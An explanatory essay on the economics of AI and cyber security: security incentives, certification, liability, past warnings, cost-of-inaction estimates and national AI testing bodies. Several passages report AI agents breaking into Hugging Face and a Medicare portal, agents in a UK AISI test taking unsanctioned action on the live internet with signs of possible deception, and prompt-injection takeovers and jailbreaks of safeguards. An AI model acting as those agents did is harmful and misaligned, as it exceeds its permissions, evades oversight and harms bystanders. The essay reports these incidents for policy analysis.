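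The main example is airlines that transfer luggage to each other, but the same numbers can describe two software firms with access to each other's systems. A firm without protection has a 20 percent chance of a break-in that costs it 1,000. Protection costs 185 and removes that risk, but it doesn't prevent a break-in through an unprotected partner, which has a 10 percent chance of happening and also costs 1,000. Two break-ins do no more damage than one. The expected costs are as follows:

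| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A invests | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| Firm A does not invest | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If firm B invests in security, firm A should too, because investing lowers A's costs from 200 to 185. If B doesn't invest, A shouldn't either, because investing would raise its costs from 280 to 285. It is therefore stable for both firms to invest or for neither to, and they can stay stuck not investing, where each loses 95 more than if both invested.

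Larger networks make this worse. An infected computer can infect every other computer it reaches, whereas a bomb can explode on only one plane. With the same figures, if nine of the ten firms on a network are unprotected, the tenth would invest only if protection cost less than about 77. Kunreuther and Heal show that the amount worth spending on protection approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

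Here, unlike with the $800 million that fell on outsiders, the firms themselves would gain if everyone invested, so they need confidence in each other more than punishment. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could refuse to take bags from airlines that don't screen them. Large AI developers could similarly refuse to connect to suppliers that fail a security test. Insurance helps less when firms have different insurers, because an insurer that covers only firm A has to allow for break-ins through firm B and so can't offer A the full discount for protecting itself. A single insurer covering both firms could offer that discount.

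One company's security can also make others less safe. A visible steering lock on one car may just send the thief to the next. By contrast, LoJack, a tracking device that Kunreuther and Heal mention, also protects the neighbours' cars, because thieves can't see which cars have it. If one developer's visible defences send a spy to its rival, the developer gains more from them than society does, and developers competing not to be the easiest target could in principle spend too much on security. I doubt that this describes AI developers today, but it means that a gap between private and public benefit doesn't always lead to too little security.

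In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) sorted these problems by how individual efforts combine. Sometimes safety depends on the total effort, as when many people build one city wall together. In a "weakest link" case, safety depends on whoever does least, as when each person builds a separate stretch of the wall and the enemy attacks the lowest. In a "best shot" case, there are several walls and only the highest counts.

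Protecting copies of a model's weights is a weakest-link problem. If a developer stores them with three cloud companies, a thief needs to steal only the worst-defended copy. A reliable defence against prompt injection would be closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory could find it and everyone could use it. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research. Even the cheapest best-shot goods can go unfunded. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked an open collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective priority, but no single company would earn much by running it.

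One of Varian's results supports the case for leaving companies alone. In the weakest-link case with identical companies, the best outcome they can reach by acting selfishly is also the best outcome for the group, however many companies there are. No company can benefit from another's extra effort, because effort above the minimum is wasted. When all the companies raise the minimum together, each has the same ratio of benefit to cost as the group.

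Real companies differ, and Varian shows that reliability then depends on the company with the least to gain relative to its costs. In an AI supply chain, that may be a small software firm. His calculation also includes only the companies' own benefits, not the benefits to others, such as patients whose records could leak.

### Buyers, bankruptcy and competition

Customers can't reward secure companies if they can't tell which ones are secure. Anderson illustrates this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a hospital choosing between two booking agents can compare their prices and try out their menus, but it can't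 easily tell which would ignore an instruction hidden in an email, so the vendor that paid for better security may be unable to charge more for it.

Independent certification is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends largely on who pays the testers. Under an older American scheme, the government tested the products it was going to rely on. Under a later European scheme, vendors paid the testers, so vendors had a reason to look for the most lenient one. The scheme that replaced it did not work satisfactorily in any of the roughly half a dozen disputed cases Anderson had been involved in. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would have the same incentive to pick a lenient one. Big customers need certificates less. A bank that spends millions on AI can hire its own testers and tell the vendor what to fix, and the fixes also benefit smaller customers of the same product.

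Liability is a weaker incentive when a breach could cause more damage than the company can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If a breach at the developer in the earlier example would cost other people $8 billion, the developer would still spend only $30 million on security and leave a 10 percent risk, because its own loss is capped at $400 million. The best level of spending for society as a whole would be $170 million, which would reduce the risk to 2.2 percent and the total expected cost from $840 million to $350 million. The largest developers have far more than $400 million to lose, so this limit would affect them only in a catastrophe, but a small firm that connects AI agents to hospital calendars could reach it after a much smaller incident.

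Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that companies can hope for a government rescue, which further limits their downside, and that founders in young industries are often overconfident. He argues that insurers could correct some of this by monitoring developers and charging careless ones more. But he expects that this would take a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, and that a market won't produce one unless the government requires developers to buy cover. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. A mandate would be good for its business, but he is also conceding that the market alone is not enough.

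The argument from competition is less clear-cut. Anderson describes what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thinks this was perfectly rational, because in many software markets the first company to attract a crowd keeps it. Customers want what other customers use and find it expensive to switch. Trout and IFP see a similar race among AI developers, in which a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. But AI models may not lock customers in as firmly as Microsoft Word did, since companies can switch many products from one model to another with modest effort.

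Competition can also lead companies to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Safety accidents raise a business's costs, so a business that has fewer of them can take sales from its rivals. As a result, the businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. But the developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates with the businesses don't capture all the benefit of a safer model.

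This result comes from a mathematical model, with no data on real companies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. In his main model, accidents cost the businesses money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, but cost the developer nothing directly. Still, the model suggests that it is too simple to say "companies underinvest", because the travel agency may be careful enough about its chatbot while the developer behind it is not.

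### Theft and harm to others

The private-incentive reply is most convincing about the theft of weights, because a leading model can be worth billions of dollars to its owner. Suppose that theft would cost the developer $1.6 billion and other people $800 million, with v and α as in the first example. The developer would spend $70 million on its own, while the best amount for society would be about $88 million. Spending the larger amount would reduce the total expected cost by only $4 million, from $190 million to $186 million. A law could easily cost more than that to write and enforce.

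There is some evidence that developers act on this interest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of December 2025 there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of weights, and some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though others had made no public commitment on security. IFP's essay acknowledges that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but criticizes Google DeepMind's published plan for models that could help cause mass casualties because it reached only SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels. That commitment may have changed since, and a company may do more than it has publicly promised.

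A developer can lose less from the theft of its model weights than the weights are worth to it, because it still has the model. It loses money if the thief sells a competing service, as a commercial rival would want to do. If an intelligence service uses its copy only to break into other countries' networks, the developer may lose almost nothing while the victims lose a great deal. The thief also escapes the commercial and legal pressures that make the developer restrict dangerous uses. The developer's interests therefore match the public's more closely when the thief is a business than when it is a state, and the developer's security spending also provides the least protection against states.

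If harm to outsiders involves no theft, the developer risks only its reputation and whatever a court might make it pay. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers can leave or demand a refund, so the company faces market pressure as well as legal liability, but bystanders have no business to withdraw.

In 2026, concern for reputation led AI companies to improve security, but only after the breach of Hugging Face became public. OpenAI then improved its monitoring and Anthropic searched its old test records, though no law required either. Anthropic found its first cases of break-ins by its agents within about a day, which suggests that an earlier search would have taken little effort, but it didn't search until a rival's embarrassment prompted it. It may not have looked sooner because the break-ins had mostly harmed other people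 (an externality), or because it didn't imagine that its agents had got out. If the second explanation is right, the problem was ignorance more than selfishness, and a warning from somebody who had seen the same problem elsewhere might have done more good than a bigger fine.

### From market failure to government action

If most of this is right, some government action can make people better off than none, at least where the victims are bystanders or the attackers are states. The action should fit the type of failure. Companies that are waiting for each other to act may need only a common deadline. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the threat of a lawsuit can't be relied on to make it careful, so the requirement has to apply before the accident. Research that everyone would use but no company would pay for may need public money.

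None of this shows that a particular government would choose well. Governments have incentives of their own. Anderson gives the example of an official who finds a flaw in widely used software. The official can report it and protect the public, or keep quiet and use it to spy on foreigners, and is more likely to get credit for the spying. Regulation and legal action are also very expensive, according to *At Risk*, a Wharton Magazine article on Kunreuther and Heal's work, though the article observes that free markets underinvest in protection that helps only if everyone adopts it. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one can slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

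The first example gives a rough idea of how accurately a government would have to estimate the damage from a breach. The $800 million cost to other people was invented, and a ministry would have to estimate the real figure. Suppose it guessed $8 billion, ten times too much, and made the developer spend $170 million on security. The total expected cost would be $190 million, the same as with no rule. Any requirement between $10 million and $170 million would have been an improvement, before counting the cost of running the scheme. That range is wide, but the ministry would have very little evidence of how much damage a serious breach would do.

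## What have the warnings said, and what has inaction cost before?

A ministry that has to guess how much damage an AI breach would do can start with expert predictions and the cost of past neglect of computer security. Neither provides a figure it can use directly, because most predictions about AI included no date or amount, and the most quoted loss figures include losses that no government measure would have prevented.

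### Warnings about AI since 2019

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) argued that an attacker could control an AI system without breaking into any computer. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign might make a self-driving car see a green light, and tampered training data might plant a backdoor. Programmers can fix ordinary software bugs, but these weaknesses come from the way models learn, and Comiter held that nobody yet knew how to fix them. He expected somebody to turn the attacks into one-click tools, as had happened with deepfakes. He gave no date because he thought important systems were already vulnerable.

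Comiter made the fairly modest request that regulators run "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules for companies that handle card payments. Before adopting an AI system, an organisation would ask what the system adds, how easily somebody could attack it, what damage would follow, what would be lost by going without it, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The programmes would be compulsory for government and for high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere. Comiter applied the questions to a filter for extremist posts and concluded that AI suited the job, because people can't read that many posts and a filter that attackers have fooled leaves the social network no worse off than having none.

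His technical claim has held up well. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, found that AI systems optimised for accuracy tend to resist attack less well, and called this an open research problem. Prompt injection, another attack through a system's inputs, is also unsolved. Comiter also imagined terrorists using the tape to stop a city's traffic, but nobody is known to have done so. Such tricks may be too fragile to make good weapons. For example, researchers printed a sweater with a pattern that hides its wearer from object-recognition software, but it generally fails outside controlled settings.

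The security expert Bruce Schneier came closer to predicting the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021), he predicted that AI systems would themselves become hackers, targeting social, economic and political systems as well as computers. He warned of a future in which AI systems hack each other and people suffer the collateral damage.

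The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) told the president and Congress in March 2021 that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*, it recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI. It predicted that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, a forecast that can't be checked until 2031. It also made the untestable claim that the AI attacks seen so far were the tip of the iceberg. ITPro points out that the commissioners included people from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but none from privacy or civil rights groups. Several of those companies could expect to sell the government the products and services the commission recommended. That may help explain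 why so much of the remedy was spending on AI, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026, was more cautious and recommended no particular policy. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in useless measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

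The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued in June by the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies, predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months, not years. The agencies wanted organisations to strengthen their defences quickly. The breach of Hugging Face came less than three weeks later, and OpenAI's agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal four days before the statement, though no one yet knew. These incidents seem to give the prediction only limited support, because they were failures at a developer, whereas the agencies were mostly worried about hostile attackers, and because "months" has no upper limit.

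American officials repeated the message that summer. Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026) quotes Michael Duffy, the federal government's acting chief information security officer, as saying that policy can no longer follow "on the heels of some major incident". Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security expected several years in which everyone is vulnerable, with a path to something more normal after a couple of years. His forecast is unusual because it can be tested, and it will prove too optimistic if things look no better in 2030.

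In November 2026 the congressional audit office, GAO, judged that the government was still not moving fast enough to match the threats. It offered 16 policy options without recommending any. One would require a person's approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action, and another would have organisations keep a simpler fallback in case the tool fails. GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The National Academies reached the same finding in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) and expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. Without common criteria, it is hard to issue a precise warning or to check one afterwards.

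### The encryption advice of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The agency explained what to do and why delay would cost money. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve. A quantum computer, a different kind of machine, could solve some of them quickly if it were large enough, but nobody has yet built one that size. Post-quantum encryption uses other problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer.

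This is ordinary cybersecurity, but AI had become part of it. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical quantum attack, developed with Claude's help, on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Experts cited in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, who wants AI companies to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". If a model can discover ways to break codes, stealing the model or its results becomes more attractive.

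The NSA told operators of military, intelligence and classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, warning that delay "exposes sensitive information, increases costs, and disrupts critical mission systems", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports. A device uses cryptography to check that its built-in software is genuine, and its maker may build that check permanently into the hardware. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA said buyers who leave out post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware at great expense.

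On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said jointly that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. Many people found the combination confusing, and there was a rumour that AI had already cracked a standard encryption key. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had broken modern encryption but thought businesses should still move quickly.

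The two statements are compatible, and a simple test by the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why. Let x be the number of years for which a secret must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

An order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, so y, the time the change takes, is about 9 years. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) cites experts who expected a code-breaking quantum computer in 10 to 20 years, so z, the time until it arrives, is between 8 and 18 years from 2026. If a diplomatic cable must stay secret for 15 years (x), then x + y is 24, and the cable is at risk even if the machine takes 18 years to arrive.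 The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read later. For a password that will expire next month, x is close to zero, and there is a problem only if the machine arrives in the next nine years. Delay can therefore already be harmful when the threat is years away, at least for people with long-lived secrets or equipment.

Moving too fast also carries risks. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) distinguishes starting immediately from finishing immediately. Some of the NSA's steps depend on earlier ones and the whole list would take months or years, so an agency that forces new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them will cause outages. R Street also notes that only 16 post-quantum products had the required federal certification by September, so the government's own testing queue is causing some of the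 delay. And since Anthropic's result concerned the new algorithms, a hurried buyer could lock in something that needs replacing again. That is probably why the NSA also asked for equipment with enough memory and processing power to switch algorithms later, which is good advice whether or not the new ones turn out to be weak.

### Warnings that came true, and one that didn't

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that intruders had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The agency's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses in how it managed computer security since 2007. In November 2014 he found 11 systems running without valid security authorisation and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The intruders had already copied most of the background-check files that summer, so this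 report, often cited as the warning the agency ignored, came too late to protect them. But the intruders took millions of personnel records in December, and the earlier reports had left plenty of time to act. A 2016 Republican staff report for the House oversight committee concluded that basic measures, such as requiring more than a password to log in, could have prevented or greatly limited the theft.

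The flaw behind the two major cyberattacks of 2017 had a similar history, except that a government had created part of the danger. The NSA had found the flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. Comiter recounts that critics blamed the agency for not disclosing it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's method of attack.

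On 12 May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the method to lock computers around the world and demand payment. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. The National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. The agency had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems.

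The usual figure for the cost to the health service, £92 million, comes from a rough estimate that the Department of Health and Social Care published in 2018. About £19 million of it is lost patient care, and nearly all the rest is computer support in the weeks and months that followed. The patient care figure may be too high, because Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared infected hospitals' activity with normal weeks and valued the lost work at only £5.9 million. They found no increase in deaths.

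Six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It was built to destroy data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The White House has not published its method. *Wired* listed losses at six companies totaling about $2.3 billion. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) estimated that the victims' customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, roughly four times what the victims lost. These estimates make $10 billion believable as an order of magnitude, but not as a precise figure.

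Only part of the $10 billion loss can be blamed on the failure to patch, because NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter patched ones. Patching every machine would have helped a great deal, but patching most of them would not have saved a company that had overlooked one. WannaCry relied on the hole to spread, so it is a much clearer example of a loss that a known and cheap measure would have prevented.

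In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, gave a famous warning that the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. The phrase was already about twenty years old. He wanted Congress to pass a bill on the security of essential services such as power and water, but the Senate blocked it twice that year. No cyberattack on the United States has since done anything like what he described. Hackers did cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. The costly attacks of the following years were less dramatic or more unusual, such as the theft of personnel files and malware that spread through a tax program and disrupted shipping.

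The inspector general named the systems, the weakness and the remedy, so anyone could check whether he was right and what the remedy would cost. Panetta's speech gave only a general picture. The NSA's advice about hardware is more like the inspector general's reports, and the Five Eyes statement is closer to Panetta's speech, although it was right that something was about to happen. This comparison is biased, because people remember the audits that came before a disaster, but inspectors report weaknesses at dozens of agencies every year, and mostly nothing dramatic follows. GAO has listed federal information security as a high-risk area since 1997. Without a count of the ignored warnings that led to nothing, no one can say how reliable such warnings are.

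### The year 2000 bug and the preparedness paradox

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

Others call this the preparedness paradox. The better a precaution works, the more unnecessary it looks, because nobody sees the disaster it prevented. The paradox is real, but it also gives an excuse to anyone who raised a false alarm, since January would have been quiet whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

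A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a quiet January is. Suppose that somebody thought it 50 percent likely that the bug was a serious danger. If it was, there was an 80 percent chance of disaster without repairs and a 10 percent chance with them. If it wasn't, there would be no disaster either way. After the repairs, nothing happens. The probability that the danger was real should then fall only from 50 percent to

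(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 percent.

If nobody had made repairs and still nothing had happened, it should fall to 17 percent. The useful evidence therefore comes from those who did not prepare.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries such as Italy, which had done much less than the United States or Australia to prepare for the Year 2000 computer bug, had few serious problems, as did the many small firms and schools that had done little. He thought that most of them had been right to wait and fix whatever broke. The comparison isn't perfect, because countries that started late often had fewer old systems and could use software that American firms had already repaired. Some failures were also serious. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Probably the danger was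 real in banks, power companies and other places with large old systems, and a good part of the money spent elsewhere was wasted.

The paradox also affects what politicians will fund. Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent preparing for natural disasters saved about $15 in later damage, but they found that American voters reward a president for spending on relief and not for spending on preparation. Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director in the House of Representatives, made a similar point about computer security in December 2026, when, according to MeriTalk, she said that it is hard to hold a ribbon-cutting next to some security licences.

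### How to put a figure on inaction

The cost of inaction is the expected loss without a security measure, minus both the expected loss with it and the cost of the measure itself. Most published figures cover only the expected loss without the measure.

The easiest way to get that number is to add up past losses. This method is concrete, but it tends to include losses that the measure would not have affected. Bergin cited a recent spate of outages, including a nationwide halt to flights, to show that the public was aware of the threat from AI. The transportation secretary told the Senate that a badly configured router caused the halt. Bergin did say that Congress must fix the problem whatever the cause, but spending on AI security would not have prevented the halt. Averages can mislead in the same way. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the average data breach cost a record $5 million,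 and the next day that people, not AI, were still behind most cyber losses. Multiplying $5 million by the number of breaches would give an enormous figure, most of it unrelated to AI.

Estimates based on past losses can also be too low, because a new technology that could fail in thousands of places at once might cause more damage than any past event.

Researchers have tried to fill that gap with scenario models. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States that left 93 million people without electricity. They put the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The expected loss depends on how likely such an attack is. If the milder version happens once in 200 years, a rarity insurers must plan for, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion a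 year, which could still justify a good deal of spending. If it happens once in 20 years, the expected loss is about $12 billion a year, and there is very little evidence for choosing between the two frequencies.

The NSA's warning instead compares the cost of protection now with the cost of repair later. This method doesn't require an estimate of the damage an attacker would do, but it is easy to overstate the later cost. Suppose that a router costs $10,000 and lasts ten years, and that a version with post-quantum protection costs $500 more. If the buyer chooses the cheaper one and has to scrap it after six years, the loss is $4,000 for the four unused years, not the full price of a new router, because the buyer would have had to replace it after ten years anyway. On these figures, the extra $500 is worth paying if the chance of having to scrap the router early is above 12.5 percent.

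For the same reason, the cost of delaying a programme is only what the delay adds to its bill, not the whole budget. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems outside national security to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035. The government will have to pay most of that whether it hurries or not, and delay could even save money if the products get cheaper and better.

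### An estimate for the booking agents

Suppose most English hospitals use AI agents to book appointments, and the health ministry is considering a rule requiring the software to screen incoming email for hidden instructions and a clerk to confirm any mass cancellation. Every figure below is an assumption except the £92 million, which is the official estimate of WannaCry's cost.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
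|---|---|
| Chance of a major disruption through the agents, per year | 10 percent |
| Cost of such a disruption | £92 million |
| Share of disruptions that start with a hidden instruction or a mass cancellation | 40 percent |
| Share of those that the rule would stop | 80 percent |
| Cost of the rule, per year | £2 million |

The expected loss without the rule is 10 percent of £92 million, or £9.2 million a year. The rule would prevent only part of that, because it does nothing about stolen tokens, failures at the software firm or badly configured routers. It prevents 0.4 × 0.8 × £9.2 million, or about £2.9 million a year. Subtracting the £2 million for screening and clerks leaves a cost of inaction of about £0.9 million a year. That is about a tenth of the full expected loss, which a campaigner could truthfully quote and many would call the cost of inaction.

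The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the yearly chance of a disruption is 5 percent, the rule prevents about £1.5 million of losses and costs £2 million, so doing nothing is cheaper. The rule breaks even at a chance of about 6.8 percent. This threshold is perhaps the calculation's most useful result, because the ministry only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 7 percent. If a disruption would cost ten times as much as WannaCry did, because patients missed cancer treatment or because every hospital had bought the same agent, inaction would cost about £27 million a year and the rule would be worth having at a yearly chance of less than 1 percent.

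Repair costs could matter more than any of this. Suppose that adding the safeguards to agents already in use would cost £5 million more than writing them into the contracts now, and that the ministry sees a 50 percent chance of eventually needing them. Missing the present round of contracts would then have an immediate expected cost of £2.5 million, more than two years' worth of the other losses. The ministry can find out the price of such a change by asking its suppliers, but it can't find out the chance of an attack that way.

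## What do national AI security bodies do?

Several governments now employ people to attack AI systems, mostly frontier models, and count how often the attacks succeed. The best-known teams work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A health ministry can hire people to test its AI booking agents in the same way, since it can't look up the chance that somebody will subvert them.

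### From access to a fix

In Britain and the United States, testers must negotiate access with the developer, who decides whether to hand over a model, which version to provide and for how long. Testers can see how the finished product behaves through an ordinary customer account. But someone who stole the model might remove its safeguards, and to learn what the thief could then do with it, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes giving UK AISI such a version, along with unreleased safeguards to attack.

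Next the testers set tasks. To test hacking, they might build a practice network with known weaknesses, tell an agent to reach a particular file, and run the exercise many times. They also have to read the steps the agent took. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such evaluations, points out in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made before the booking.

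Testers need many runs to catch rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100, the chance that 122 runs all look clean is 0.99 to the power of 122, or about 29 percent. If it does so in one run out of 1,000, the chance rises to 89 percent, yet a product with a million users would still misbehave every day.

The computing power allowed for each test run also affects the result. If an agent runs out when it is halfway into the target network, the testers will record a failure. AISI warned in July 2026 that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on cheap tests, and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A testing body that is short of money will therefore tend to find models safer than they are.

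The testers also try to break the safeguards. In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025 after two years of evaluations, AISI reported that its staff had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get round the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

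Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a prompt injection, they let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, although CAISI could not have forced it to. If that is accurate, the process went about as well as it can. It helped that the flaws were partly in ordinary software around the model, which engineers know how to repair. When the weakness is in the model itself, as with prompt injection in general, the developer may have no real fix.

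### An escape from a government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident much like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against misuse switched off, took two. According to the technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the attempts failed and did no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour showed signs of possible deception and was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

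Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but this isn't a failure rate for any product. AISI pooled runs from several models, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither of the two offending models was on sale in the form AISI tested.

The timing is more embarrassing than the number, because AISI's agents were loose on the internet from 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had warned the whole field. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, so most of the delay seems to have come before anybody noticed, as at the companies. AISI deserves some credit for its candour, since it had published a count for each model by 5 August, about a week after the activity ended.

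### How the main bodies compare

The table compares AISI and CAISI with their nearest counterparts. The staff and budget figures for Europe and South Korea are from 2024 and 2025, so some will have changed.

| Body | Main job | Legal power over developers | Staff | Budget | Access to models | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models for security risks | None | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | By agreement, often before release | Trend reports, test results, its own incident |
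| US CAISI | Tests frontier models, writes guidance | None | "Tiny" (Associated Press) | $10 million a year | By agreement, often before release | Model reports until mid-2026 |
| US National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | Decides which models count as "covered" | None under the order | Classified | Classified | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models | Can demand access, order a recall and seek fines | Over 125 | €46.5 million at launch | By legal demand if necessary | Guidelines and a code of practice |
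| ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency | Advises on cybersecurity and certification | None over AI models | Just over 100 | About €26 million a year | No right of access | Annual threat reports |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Approves generative AI services for the public | Can refuse or stop a service | Unknown | Unknown | Compulsory before public launch | Lists of registered services |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Research and testing | None; a ministry enforces the law | About 30 planned | Part of a state research institute | By agreement | Research and guidance |

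AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's director has called the new remit clearer and more focused.

It also means that nobody in particular at AISI is now responsible for the equality and privacy problems that most worried the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Much of AISI's leadership comes from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. These ties are a reason for some suspicion, but few people elsewhere have learned to test a frontier model.

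CAISI also started as an AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. Its budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of its parent institute has run it since.

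CAISI could still publish useful work. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A buyer could act on that finding, but a government has an obvious interest in publishing its rivals' failures, and the finding would be easier to trust if CAISI had examined American models as openly.

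The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the Western bodies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, of which it is part, has been able to demand a general-purpose model for testing, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model. The office's technical capacity is less certain, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, knows a great deal about attacks on ordinary computer systems but has no comparable powers over AI models.

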